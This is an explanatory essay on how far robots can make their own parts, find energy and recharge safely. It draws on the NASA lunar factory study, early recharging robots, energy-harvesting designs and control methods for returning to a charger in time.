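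Mass is a natural measure for space engineers, who pay for every kilogram they launch. Freitas and Merkle cite a calculation that 96 per cent closure would reduce the material sent to the Moon by a factor of 25. On Earth, 50 kilograms of freight is cheap to move, so it matters more whether only a specialised factory can make the parts.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, arrived at the 70 per cent figure for a small spacecraft that would mine asteroids and print copies of itself. It would carry its microelectronics from Earth. A more ambitious design, in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), would make 95 to 99 per cent of each robot from asteroid material. A single probe would bring the remaining parts, enough for 3,000 robots. The paper describes this as 100 per cent closure until the supplies run out. That is generous,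 because any machine could be called fully closed while it still had a stock of the parts it couldn't make. The more useful figure is 3,000, the number of robots at which the population would stop growing.

### Chips, bearings, motors and magnets

Different designs need much the same parts from outside. Chips come first, because making them takes such heavy equipment. The difficulty is making that equipment, rather than making enough chips. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine could make its own weight in chips in about 24 days. But the lenses, pumps, valves and pure chemicals that chip-making requires all come from other specialised machines, which have parts of their own.

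The equipment for making parts can also be too heavy for a small robot. Borgue and Hein wanted a probe of less than 100 kilograms, but the printers then available for solar cells and electronics weighed more than that by themselves. The probe would have had to carry such a printer and eventually copy it.

Bearings are comparatively simple, but they need hard, smooth surfaces made to very fine tolerances. NASA's 1980 team listed ball bearings and precision instruments alongside microelectronics as parts that might have to come from Earth. Motors need bearings, tightly wound coils of insulated wire and, in most compact designs, strong permanent magnets. The strongest common magnets contain neodymium, a metal that is hard to separate from the similar elements found with it. A motor's housing is easier to make, since a plastic 3D printer can produce it.

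Designers can avoid some of these parts by accepting a cruder machine. RepRap users did this when they changed the bearings. The asteroid design would do this on a larger scale, with helper machines controlled by gears, levers, springs and cams, using eighteenth- and nineteenth-century methods. These helpers could do repetitive work without chips, and the supplied electronics would go only into the robots.

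Making a missing part usually means adding equipment, and the new equipment has parts too. The paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* states the full requirement: a self-replicating factory must make every one of its components and also every tool that makes them. NASA's team asked whether such a list ever ends. Suppose a factory starts with P parts, and making each part requires on average r further parts that are not yet on the list. If the same ratio holds at every step, the complete list has

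P + Pr + Pr² + Pr³ + …

parts, which adds up to P/(1 − r) when r is below 1. With r at 0.5 the factory doubles in size, and with r at 0.9 it grows tenfold. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends.

r should eventually fall below 1 because one lathe makes thousands of different parts, and most machines use the same kinds of shafts, wires and screws. Later additions therefore increasingly need things the factory already makes. The industrial economy shows that the list is finite, but the NASA team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

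Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit gives some idea of the scale required. Freitas and Merkle describe how, starting in 1918, Henry Ford built a 1,100-acre complex that took in iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber, largely from his own mines and plantations, and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. They credit it with nearly complete closure for the parts and assembly of cars. But those cars contained no microchips, and River Rouge did not build copies of itself. A self-reproducing factory would also have to make its own furnaces and rolling mills.

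### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed attempt to design a self-reproducing factory came from a 1980 summer study that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held at the University of Santa Clara. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982) describes a 100-tonne "seed" that would land on the Moon, unfold into a disc 120 metres across and then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year.

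The seed would take a year to set up. Some mobile robots would first put up a small solar array for temporary power while others levelled the ground. Five paving robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight and cast it into basalt slabs for the floor. Once the factory was running, mining robots would strip soil from a pit around it. Inside, a chemical sector would extract the useful elements from the soil, a fabrication sector would turn them into parts and electronics, and an assembly sector would put the parts together (Freitas and Zachary, 1981).

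The team began by assuming both the 100-tonne mass and the one-year replication time. Freitas and Merkle explain that 100 tonnes, roughly the mass of four Apollo lunar modules, seemed a believable load for future NASA rockets. The team then estimated the mass of each subsystem to see whether a factory able to replicate itself in a year could weigh about that much.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
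|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Fabrication of parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Assembly sector | 0.1–1.2 |
| Computer, warehouse, transport and navigation | 5.2 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

Estimates of the total range from below 100 tonnes to above it, so the assumption was at least not absurd. The power estimates vary more widely, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Gilbreath call the design a "proof of principle" and its numbers crude estimates.

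The laboratory robots from Cornell, MIT and Columbia do only assembly. In the table's estimates for a self-reproducing factory, the assembly sector and the mobile assembly robots together account for less than 7 per cent of the mass, while chemical processing and the solar canopy make up about 60 per cent or more.

The team worked out closure element by element. For each chemical element they calculated an extraction ratio, the kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of product:

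R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the process recovers, which the team took to be 93 per cent. Iron is easy to supply because it makes up 13 per cent of the soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a product that was 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram.

If the factory processed only 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, it would recover less than 2 per cent of the copper it needs. Copper is such a small part of the product that this shortfall would reduce closure by only about one percentage point, so the factory could reach 99 per cent closure by mass and still have almost no wire for its motors.

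The team found the same pattern for whole factories. For all three factory compositions it considered, closure passed 90 per cent once the factory processed 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Reaching 100 per cent took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 for one with the 84 elements that American industry used. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest.

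The 45-kilogram design keeps its figure low by avoiding scarce elements. At that ratio, no more than 0.06 per cent of the factory could be copper, or 60 kilograms in 100 tonnes. Aluminium, which is plentiful on the Moon, can also carry current, though it makes bulkier motors. Having the right elements is not enough, since a factory with plenty of silicon may still be unable to make a chip.

The figure of 90 to 96 per cent closure that later accounts sometimes give for the lunar factory comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing, cited by Freitas and Gilbreath. The equipment in those studies made other products and did not reproduce. The team concluded that complete closure was possible in principle but that partial closure might be more practical in the near term.

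They estimated that a description of the factory would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which was a great deal in 1980 but now fits on a phone. Running the factory is much harder than storing its description, and the study allowed for people on Earth to supervise or even steer the machines. In 2020 Borgue and Hein still considered AI too weak to manage mining and manufacturing on this scale. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens that objection somewhat, but better software does not reduce the mass of the chemical plant.

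NASA never built the lunar factory, though the team had recommended starting at once on a simple laboratory demonstration and working up from there. Four decades later, Borgue and Hein wrote that self-replicating probes were still hypothetical and that nobody had published an integrated assessment of them since the 1980s.

### Factories that make humanoid robots

On Earth, the machines that come closest to making robots are in ordinary factories where people also work. "Robots building robots" has become a popular headline for these factories, as in Koetsier's (2026) article on the company Agile Robots, *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*. The phrase could describe a cart that brings motors to a workbench, an arm that fits the motors into a robot, or a plant that turns metal and plastic into finished robots without people. The first is common, the second has a long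 history, and the third would be new.

The robot maker 1X opened a plant in Hayward, California, in April 2026 to build NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. 1X (2026) calls it the most vertically integrated humanoid factory in the United States, meaning that the company makes an unusually large share of the parts itself, including motors, batteries, transmissions, sensors and structural parts. Fully automated lines wind the copper coils for the motors. This is progress toward closure on one of the difficult parts, but the robot's main computer is a Jetson Thor bought from Nvidia.

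The plant had more than 200 employees when it opened. 1X puts the plant's capacity at 10,000 robots a year and plans for more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. These are capacity figures, so they don't measure how many NEOs exist. For comparison, companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, most of them Chinese, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026).

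According to the same Bloomberg article, the factory did not use NEOs to build more NEOs as of May 2026, although the founder, Bernt Børnich, said that this was the long-term goal. In final assembly, the parts go onto a spine, and the finished robot then does squats and yoga poses to test its joints. The company's video of the plant shows many people. Børnich said that expanding production would take much more skilled labour and "a lot of hands that know how to help build".

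A NEO that carried boxes of parts around the factory would be useful but would add little to closure, because a conveyor belt can do the same. Assembling the parts would add more to it, since people still do that work. Even then, the robots would depend on the machines that cut the metal and wind the coils, and on the people who repair those machines.

Factories have long been getting closer to running without workers. In the 1970s, a study for Japan's industry ministry proposed a plant in which ten people would do the work of about 750, and listed "self-reproduction" among its goals. Freitas and Zachary also describe a plant, announced by the Japanese company Fanuc in 1980, where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". It was to have 100 supervisory staff and produce about $70 million worth of goods in its first year.

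That is $700,000 of output per employee, in 1980 dollars. If 1X sold 10,000 robots a year at the list price with its opening staff of about 200, the figure would be $1 million, which is less after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough, because the products differ and 1X makes many of its own parts. Still, the 1980 plan called for fewer people per dollar of robots than a new humanoid factory would need in 2026 at full capacity, so humanoids have not yet made staffing at robot factories unusually low.

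They might do so later. The NASA report mentions the argument that an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars could build an assembly line. Unlike cars or vacuum cleaners, humanoids could, at least in theory, do some of the work of building and running the line that makes them, because they can use tools and workspaces designed for people.

This is presumably what Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had in mind in February 2026 when he said that the company's humanoid, Optimus, would be the first von Neumann machine, meaning a machine that reproduces itself. The NASA study distinguished two ways machines could reproduce themselves. In one, a single device makes all of its own parts. A humanoid is badly suited to that because it contains no furnace, chemical plant or chip-making equipment. In the other, a collection of machines makes more of every machine in the collection. Optimus could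 belong to such a collection and do the assembly, maintenance and repair.

The collection would then be the von Neumann machine, and it would have to include mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories. A humanoid that could do every job in a robot factory would remove the need for people only there. Chip factories and the suppliers of their lenses and chemicals would still need people, or humanoids trained for that work too. Musk's forecast therefore depends more on how many other industries Tesla's robots can learn to run than on how many robots Tesla can make.

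## How do robots find and take in energy?

Robots have come further in obtaining energy than in making their own parts. Many drive to a charger without help, a few have plugged themselves into ordinary wall sockets, and some have run on sunlight or dead flies. A robot has to reach a source of energy and convert that energy into a form it can use. Chargers and sockets make this easy because a power company has already generated the electricity and delivered it. Robots that run on sunlight or flies don't need a power company, but they have so far been able to do very little.

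### Chargers built for the robot

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two robots in Bristol in 1948 and 1949 that were designed to recharge themselves. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie. Each had three wheels, a photocell that turned with the front wheel, a shell that doubled as a touch sensor, and two vacuum tubes. The tubes stood in for two brain cells, because Walter suspected that a brain's abilities depend more on how its cells are connected than on how many it has.

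Owen Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), explains the circuit using Walter's unpublished notes. Each tube controlled a relay, an electrically operated switch. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel and the photocell while the tortoise crept forward, so it travelled in loops. The signal from a moderate light, amplified by both tubes, closed the second relay, which stopped the steering and sent the tortoise towards the light at full speed. A bright light could also open the first relay after only one stage of amplification. The steering motor then restarted at half speed, and the tortoise veered away.

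A low battery was supposed to weaken this last response so that the tortoise could recharge. As the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less, so a lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise would no longer open the first relay. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger in a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery would keep away from the lamp, and one with a low battery would drive up to it. The charger would keep the tortoise still until the battery was full, and then the lamp would drive it out again. The design needed no battery gauge or explicit rule for when to recharge.

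The recharging system for Walter's robot tortoises may never have worked. Holland found no record of a tortoise completing the whole cycle. Long-exposure photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but not how much charge its battery held. A BBC newsreel commentator told viewers in 1950 that Elsie ran home when its batteries began to fail, but someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to make it move in a straight line for that shot. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement. Walter wrote that most of the tortoises, left alone, would run out of energy before they found a suitable light.

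According to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*, Holland's team restored one of a batch of six tortoises made in 1951 and built two replicas. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), an online guide to the circuit, reports that neither the restored machine nor replicas of the 1951 design have switched from avoiding bright light to approaching it. The guide suggests that the relay contacts need finer adjustment and the room needs the right level of light. Elsie may have behaved differently, since its tubes were not the same as those in the 1951 machines.

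The guide also quotes a rival explanation from 1951 by K. H. Fletcher, who thought that a weak battery could no longer run the steering motor, so the tortoise failed to turn away from the lamp. Fletcher may have seen this happen, or may have assumed that the recharging worked and guessed at the reason. Despite these doubts, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor* still states as fact that the tortoises returned to the hutch to recharge.

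Robot vacuum cleaners now return to a dock to recharge every day, and they measure the battery's charge directly. In a common design, the dock sends out two overlapping infrared beams, and the robot steers to stay in the overlap until its metal contacts touch the dock's.

A robot can't work while it recharges, which is expensive in a factory. In 2025, the Chinese robot maker UBTech introduced Walker S2, a humanoid that changes its own batteries instead. It backs up to a rack, reaches behind itself, takes out the empty battery and inserts a charged one. The exchange takes about three minutes, and a second battery keeps the robot running in the meantime. The rack then recharges the empty battery from the mains. Walker S2 is out of use for less time than a robot that waits at a charger, but it depends just as much on equipment that people set up.

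### Ordinary wall sockets

Most buildings have dozens of sockets where a robot could recharge if it can find one and plug itself in. The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University had a robot that could do this by 1962. APL's *The Mobile Automaton* describes how the robot felt its way along corridor walls with an arm. Two small switches at the end of the arm kept contact with the wall, and two more detected the outline of a socket's cover plate. When the battery was low and the arm met a plate, the robot stopped and pushed two prongs into the socket. It stayed until it had enough charge or, if the socket was dead, withdrew the prongs and looked for another.

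This first machine once ran unaided for 21 hours around a circuit of two halls and two connecting corridors, recharging about 25 times from four sockets. It could use only sockets at one height. Its larger successor, which the press called the Hopkins Beast, moved its arm up and down to find the top and bottom of the plate. Ron McConnell, who worked on the Beast as a student engineer, described the rest of the routine in 2008 letters that appear in *1962-5*, an online history of the robot. If the prongs did not go in, the Beast tried again at the right height for a socket mounted upside down. If it found no current, a function called THWIT, short for "The Hell With It", made it unplug and leave.

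The team later added sonar, which kept the Beast in the middle of the corridor, and a camera that looked for rectangles with the proportions of a cover plate, even from across the hall. Circuits of individual transistors controlled the Beast, which had no computer, and the engineers changed its behaviour by moving cables on a patch board.

The Beast's battery lasted about three hours, and its longest run lasted 40.6 hours, until a mechanical part failed. It must have recharged many times during that run, in corridors that nobody had altered for it. The run may not have been continuous, however. *1962-3*, a companion page, reprints an article by a *Mechanix Illustrated* reporter who visited in June 1964 or shortly before. The engineers had paused a survival test for the weekend, taken the Beast to their workshop on a cart to finish charging, and put it back at the same socket on Monday. The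 reporter watched it travel down the corridor, get its head stuck in some railings, free itself, return to the socket and plug in. It then left the socket early and moved about erratically. Its circuits tended to overheat while it charged.

According to *1962-5*, the Beast spent 1,669 of its 1,929 operating hours (87 per cent) charging. That share seems too high for a three-hour battery that the engineers expected to recharge in 40 minutes, so the total may include long periods when the robot simply stood plugged in. But a second magazine report from 1964 also put the share at over three-quarters. A robot with a job to do would need to spend much less of its time charging.

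In June 2009 the Californian company Willow Garage did the same with a general-purpose robot. The robotics blog Hizook reported that the company's PR2, which has wheels and two arms, plugged itself into nine different office sockets. *Autonomous Door Opening and Plugging In with a Personal Robot* (Meeussen, Wise and colleagues, 2010) describes how the robot viewed the plug and the socket in the same camera image and moved its arm to reduce the distance between them. This meant it did not need to know exactly how the camera and the arm were aligned.

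Early versions of PR2's software needed a checkerboard pattern on the plug and worked only on orange sockets, though the team soon extended it to others. The office also made the task easier because it had no stairs or round doorknobs, and the programmers had PR2 skip locked doors and go on to sockets it could reach (Popular Science, 2009). We can't infer from nine sockets in one accessible office how often PR2 would have succeeded in an unfamiliar house.

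Intel's research robot Marvin lined up its plug without a camera, using antennas in the plug to detect the 60-hertz electric field that mains wiring gives off. This method works on any live socket. A dead socket would give Marvin no field to follow, so it would not have to plug in to discover that the socket was dead, as the Beast did.

### Food and waste

A robot that could run on plants or rubbish would not need to recharge from a socket. One way to do this is with a microbial fuel cell, which uses bacteria to get electricity from organic matter. The bacteria live in a chamber without oxygen, where they break down the organic matter and release electrons. The electrons pass to an electrode and travel through a wire to a second electrode, powering a circuit on the way. Hydrogen ions reach the second electrode through a membrane between the two halves of the cell, and combine there with the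 electrons and oxygen to form water.

Chris Melhuish, Ioannis Ieropoulos, John Greenman and their colleagues, also in Bristol, have built several robots that run on such cells without a conventional battery. EcoBot-I, from 2002, ran on sugar and moved towards light. It used the chemical ferricyanide in place of oxygen, and such a cell stops when the ferricyanide runs out. EcoBot-II, from 2004, took oxygen from the air and could run on dead flies, rotten fruit and crustacean shells. After being fed eight houseflies, it operated for 12 days, moving towards light and transmitting its sensor readings.

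The energy in the flies limited EcoBot-II's power. A dead housefly holds very roughly 100 joules of chemical energy, so eight hold about 800. Even if the bacteria had converted all of it to electricity, that would average less than a thousandth of a watt over twelve days, or just over a million seconds, assuming the flies were the robot's only fuel. The robot could move only because it stored charge and used it in short bursts.

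People had to feed EcoBot-II. EcoBot-III, from 2010, collected food and water from its surroundings, digested the food in 48 small fuel cells and got rid of the waste. It ran this way for seven days without being refilled by hand. Some people have called it the first truly self-sustaining robot, which seems generous to me because it ran in an enclosed arena that its builders had stocked.

Burning food releases its energy much faster than bacteria can. This was the idea behind EATR, the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, a US military vehicle planned with funding from the defence research agency DARPA. It would have gathered plants with a robotic arm and burned them to drive a steam engine. Its designers estimated that it could travel 160 kilometres on about 70 kilograms of vegetation.

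An early description of EATR mentioned organic energy sources other than plants, and in July 2009 several news outlets reported that the military was developing a robot that would eat corpses. The project's two companies, Robotic Technology and Cyclone Power, replied that EATR would be strictly vegetarian and that desecrating the dead is a war crime. The robot was supposed to use its sensors to distinguish suitable plants from everything else. The companies never demonstrated a complete robot that gathered its own fuel.

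### Sunlight and heat

Sunlight needs no gathering or digesting, but in a forest the sunny places keep moving. RaccoonBot hangs from a wire between two trees and drives along it to find the best spot for its solar panel. Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt (2025), in *RaccoonBot*, describe a search by trial and error. The robot moves, measures the panel's power, remembers the best position so far and uses the change in power to choose its next direction. Each new position is

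xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + Δx × I

where Δx is a step along the wire and I is a factor that shrinks as the search goes on, so the steps become shorter until the robot settles. It searches again when the power falls 20 per cent below the best reading. The first search starts with steps of 7.8 metres. Later ones start with 2.25 metres, because the best spot has probably not moved far and a shorter search uses less energy. If the panel gives less than 0.05 watts, the robot does not search at all.

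In five trials, 25 minutes apart, the best spot moved irregularly as the shadows shifted, and the power fell whenever the robot stayed still, so searching was worthwhile. Mendez-Flores and colleagues conclude that RaccoonBot achieves energy autonomy, but the solar trials spanned less than two hours. A robot staying in the forest for months would also have to get through nights and cloudy weeks.

Lee, Torres Crespo and colleagues (2026), in *SunLightBots*, did without solar cells, batteries and motors altogether. Their robots weigh less than a gram. The moving part is a curved silicone beam with a strip of liquid crystal elastomer, a rubbery material that contracts when it warms up. The robot repeats a simple cycle:

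1. Light heats the strip, which contracts and pulls on the beam.
2. The beam stores elastic energy until it suddenly snaps downwards.
3. The snap closes small shutters that put the strip in the shade.
4. The strip cools and relaxes, the beam snaps back, and the shutters open again.

The device swims with a paddle attached underneath and crawls with a pair of slanted legs. A stiffer version jumped more than 20 times in a row without losing height. The light supplies the energy, and the shutters act as the controller.

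The beam in the SunLightBots snaps under "one sun", the strength of full sunlight (100 milliwatts per square centimetre). But Lee and colleagues showed the swimmer and the crawler moving under 1.5 suns, and the jumper needed about 1.9. Outdoors, those robots would need a lens or mirror to concentrate the light. They are still a clear advance on earlier robots of this kind, which needed about two suns to walk and more than six to jump. The SunLightBots cannot yet turn towards light or search for it.

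Robots might also get energy from differences in temperature. An ordinary heat engine sits between something hot and something cold. Kuperman, Ben-Abu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous thermodynamic cycles via robotic mobility and sensing*, propose a robot that carries its engine from one to the other, for example from asphalt at 65 °C in the summer sun to nearby grass at 25 °C.

The engine would consist of gas-filled capsules with magnets at their ends. Each capsule has elastic sections that are stable in either a short or a long shape. On hot ground the gas expands until the capsule snaps into its long shape, and on cold ground it contracts until the capsule snaps back. Each snap moves a magnet quickly past a wire coil, generating a pulse of electricity.

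For such a robot, the best route is not always the shortest. The planning program gives every stretch of a route a cost:

cost = energy spent on moving − α × energy harvested

Harvested energy counts only on stretches that cross between a hot zone and a cold one. The number α, from 0 to 1, expresses how much the robot relies on harvesting. At 0 the robot takes the shortest route, and at higher values it makes detours to cross between zones more often. Even when α is 1, a detour is worthwhile only if the crossings yield more energy than the extra distance uses.

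So far these journeys have taken place only in simulation. In the physical experiment, electromagnets pushed capsules around a water-filled tube between a reservoir at 75 °C and another of ice water. The capsules snapped open at the hot end and shut at the cold end, as intended. This confirms the cycle but does not show an energy gain, because the electromagnets ran on pulses of 10 amps, and Kuperman and colleagues leave improving the electrical output for later. Even a perfect heat engine operating between 65 °C and 25 °C can turn only about 12 per cent of the heat it absorbs into work.

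### What a walking humanoid needs

Tesla said in 2022 that its prototype humanoid, Optimus, used about 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly. Most robots that harvest energy have collected far less power than that. The solar figure in the table assumes a panel that converts 20 per cent of the light to electricity.

| Source | Power | What 500 watts would take |
|---|---|---|
| Eight houseflies over 12 days, as in EcoBot-II | Less than 0.001 W | More than 500,000 such robots |
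| RaccoonBot's solar panel in the shade | About 0.07 W | About 7,000 panels |
| Solar panel in full sun | About 200 W per square metre | 2.5 square metres |
| Ordinary American wall socket | Up to about 1,800 W | Less than a third of one socket |

SunLightBots reach 89 watts per kilogram only briefly, at the peak of a snap, and must then cool down and warm up again before the next one. That peak is therefore not comparable with the roughly 7 watts per kilogram that a 70-kilogram humanoid using 500 watts needs continuously. The beam releases energy over a shorter time but does not add any. A robot with a few square centimetres in full sun receives a few tenths of a watt, however suddenly it releases the energy.

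A humanoid robot could get enough power to walk by burning plants. A kilogram of dry wood gives roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of heat. If a small steam engine turned a tenth of that into electricity, the robot could walk for about 50 minutes before it needed another kilogram. It would have to carry the engine while it searched for more wood.

Solar cells on a humanoid robot's body would not collect enough energy to keep it walking. The body might present half a square metre to the sun, which would yield 100 watts at midday, about what Optimus uses while sitting. Panels on the ground are more promising. Eight hours of walking takes 4 kilowatt-hours, which about four square metres of panels could collect in a day in a sunny place. But the robot would have to keep returning to them, and they would need wiring, a charger and a large battery for cloudy weather. Where there is already an electricity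 grid, charging from a socket is cheaper and also works at night.

Capable robots thus depend on the grid mainly because they cannot carry a big enough solar panel, not because sunlight is scarce. A group of humanoids could in principle run on its own solar panels for years, but the panels and batteries would eventually wear out, and no robot can yet make new ones from raw materials.

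## How is a survival program written?

A survival program has to make the robot stop working and leave for the charger while it still has enough energy to get there. The simplest rule is to leave whenever the battery falls below a fixed level. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) calls this a standard approach in both research and commercial robots, and engineers still use it. For example, the simulated robots in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) go to charge when they have 25 per cent of their energy left.

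### Leaving in time

A rule that sends a robot back to its charger at a fixed battery level doesn't account for distance. Suppose a robot has a 40 watt-hour battery, uses 50 watts and travels at 1 metre per second. If it turns back at 20 per cent, it has 8 watt-hours left, enough to drive for 576 seconds, or 576 metres. If it is 720 metres from the charger at that point, it will stop 144 metres short. If it is only 50 metres away, it needs just 0.7 watt-hours to get back, so the same rule wastes working time by making it stop work with 8 watt-hours left.

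An engineer can raise the threshold until it is high enough for the robot to return from the farthest point it will visit. This works well enough in a small flat, but in a large field the robot would keep going back to charge before it needed to.

The alternative is to calculate the trip. Covering a distance d at speed v takes d/v seconds, and a robot that draws power P uses P × d/v of energy on the way. If E is the stored energy and E_min is the reserve that the robot should never touch, it must always keep to

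E − E_min ≥ P × d / v

For the robot 720 metres away, the trip takes 720 seconds at 50 watts, which is 36,000 joules or 10 watt-hours. With a reserve of 2 watt-hours on top of that, it has to leave when the battery is down to 12 watt-hours.

*Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) builds a rule of this kind into a program with three modes:

1. In the first mode, the robot works until its remaining energy is only just enough for the trip back.
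2. In the second, it drives to the charging station and does nothing else.
3. In the third, it charges, and then it returns to work.

The distance in the formula has to be the length of the actual route, and hills, rough ground or a detour can make the trip take more energy than expected. *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* therefore uses an upper bound on the energy needed to reach the charger. Checking the next destination as well as the present position also helps. In some methods that the review *Coverage Path Planning* (2026) describes, a robot goes to a new spot only if it has enough energy to get there and back to base. To work 100 metres farther out, our robot would need enough for 920 metres of driving, or 12.8 watt-hours above its reserve. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions*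 (2025) applies the same test to a whole planned path, and the robot keeps its old plan if the new one would use any of the reserve.

The formula also assumes the charger is available. In the hospital simulation, the average wait for a charger ranged from about 20 minutes, for two robots with small batteries, to 487 minutes, for six robots with batteries twice the size. The bigger batteries did not solve the problem, because the robots always charged to full and occupied the chargers for longer. With a second charger, the fleet of two no longer had to queue. A robot that uses power while it waits would have to count the wait as part of the trip.

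### Persistification

The three-mode program switches abruptly from work to travel. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) describes a smoother method, which lets the robot continue its task as far as its battery allows. The paper calls this "persistification" because it turns a task that would end when the battery ran out into one that can continue indefinitely.

The task program produces a command û at every moment, such as a speed and direction. A second program then chooses the command u that the motors will receive:

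minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to E_min ≤ E ≤ E_chg

The first part is the squared difference between the two commands, so the robot follows the task program unless doing so would take its energy outside the limits. E_chg is the energy level at full charge. The second program does not depend on the task, so an engineer can add it to almost any existing controller.

As it stands, the limit on energy is not much use for steering. The robot chooses movements, not energy levels, and by the time E has fallen to E_min it may be far from a charger. A control barrier function turns the limit into a condition on each movement. The engineer defines a safety margin h, which is positive as long as the robot is safe, and then requires that

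rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may do so. At zero it may not shrink at all.

The distance-aware rule supplies a suitable margin, h, which *Control Barrier Functions* also uses. It is the stored energy minus the reserve and the energy needed to reach a charger. Suppose our robot uses 50 watts whatever it does. When it drives directly away from the charger, its margin falls by 100 joules a second, because it uses 50 joules and adds another 50 to the energy needed for the trip back. If it keeps the same distance from the charger, the margin falls by 50 joules a second. Driving straight back leaves the margin unchanged, because the energy needed for the trip falls as fast as the battery drains. With γ at 0.01 per second, the condition gives the following results.

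| Margin left | Fastest loss allowed | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 joules (2.8 watt-hours) | 100 joules a second | Drive in any direction |
| 5,000 joules (1.4 watt-hours) | 50 joules a second | Keep its distance or move closer |
| None | None | Drive straight back at full speed |

The robot's path thus starts to bend towards the charger well before it has to turn back. *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control via PDE-Constrained Optimization for Long-Duration Autonomy* (2026) reports this in a test with four real robots. A robot that started with 29 per cent charge could have followed another robot towards the target, but took a route closer to the charging zone. The robot with the least charge, 24 per cent, went to the zone first.

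Notomista and Egerstedt's own version uses a map of the energy available at each place instead of a distance term. The map can represent charging docks or patches of sunlight that move during the day. The battery gains charge where the map's value is above a critical level and loses it elsewhere. The charge's rate of change therefore depends on the robot's position and not directly on the command, so they must apply the barrier condition twice, first to the energy and then to the resulting margin, to get a condition on movement. To be cautious, they also assume that the battery always drains as fast as it would with the motors at full power.

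A robot that only had to keep its battery above the minimum charge could leave the charger almost immediately and soon need to return. Notomista and Egerstedt added a second condition that keeps the robot at the charger until its battery is full. In a simulation of one robot exploring an area without this condition, the robot visited the charging areas more often and deviated more in total from the task's commands.

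With both conditions, the simulated robot kept its energy within the limits, but it divided its time between the more and less interesting parts of the area less accurately than a robot with unlimited energy would have. Notomista and Egerstedt then tested the method on seven small wheeled robots in a 4.5 by 3.5 metre arena with wireless chargers along one edge. The robots had to spread out and watch the whole floor. The measured charge of all seven batteries stayed within the limits, but coverage got worse whenever some robots were away charging.

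This is good evidence that the method works on real batteries, which the six-robot demonstration in *Control Barrier Functions* only simulated. But the arena was tiny, and the robots knew where the chargers were. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model of the robot and its surroundings, so it does not cover a broken charger, a blocked route or a battery that has aged more than the engineer assumed.

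### When energy is part of the goal

In persistification, energy only limits how the robot carries out its task. Some other designs make energy part of the robot's goal, so the program weighs it against other things.

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, and Spier wrote *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997), which analyses how a robot cycles through working, looking for fuel and refuelling. The robot can fail at either the work or the refuelling. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans. If it charges for too long, so many cans pile up that it could not clear them even if it spent all its remaining time collecting. The chapter calls this an irrecoverable deficit, and a flat battery is another.

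McFarland and Spier showed that a robot can balance two needs with a simple rule. For each need, the robot multiplies its deficit, which is how much of something it lacks, by a cue, which is how strongly its surroundings indicate that it can get some. It then acts on the need with the larger product. Suppose its energy deficit is 0.5 and the cue from a distant charger is 0.2, which gives 0.10. Its work deficit is 0.3 and the cue from nearby work is 0.5, which gives 0.15, so it keeps working. When the energy deficit reaches 0.8, the product for charging rises to 0.16 and the robot heads for the charger. The cue gets stronger as the robot approaches, so it is unlikely to turn back halfway.

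Wawerla and Vaughan object that this rule reacts only to the present and cannot account for what a robot loses by switching between activities. This is a serious weakness for survival because, if cues fade with distance, a robot far from its charger will turn back later than one close by, even though it should turn back with more charge left.

Their own model looks ahead. A robot earns reward for work, and the reward is worth less the later the work gets done. They found that only two departure rules make economic sense. The robot should either leave with just enough energy to reach the charger, or not leave at all and work until the battery is empty. The second is better when

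R₊ ≥ R₀ × q / (1 − q)

R₀ is the reward from the first work session, R₊ is the extra reward from using the return trip's energy for work, and q is the share of its value that work keeps over one full cycle. The right-hand side is the total value of all later sessions. If work keeps 90 per cent of its value, the later sessions are worth nine times the first one, and the robot should go back to charge. If work keeps only 10 per cent, they are worth a ninth of it, and running the battery flat may well be the better choice. Wawerla and Vaughan give rescue missions as an example of work that loses its value quickly. Their model doesn't include the price of the robot, which would make an owner more reluctant to lose it.

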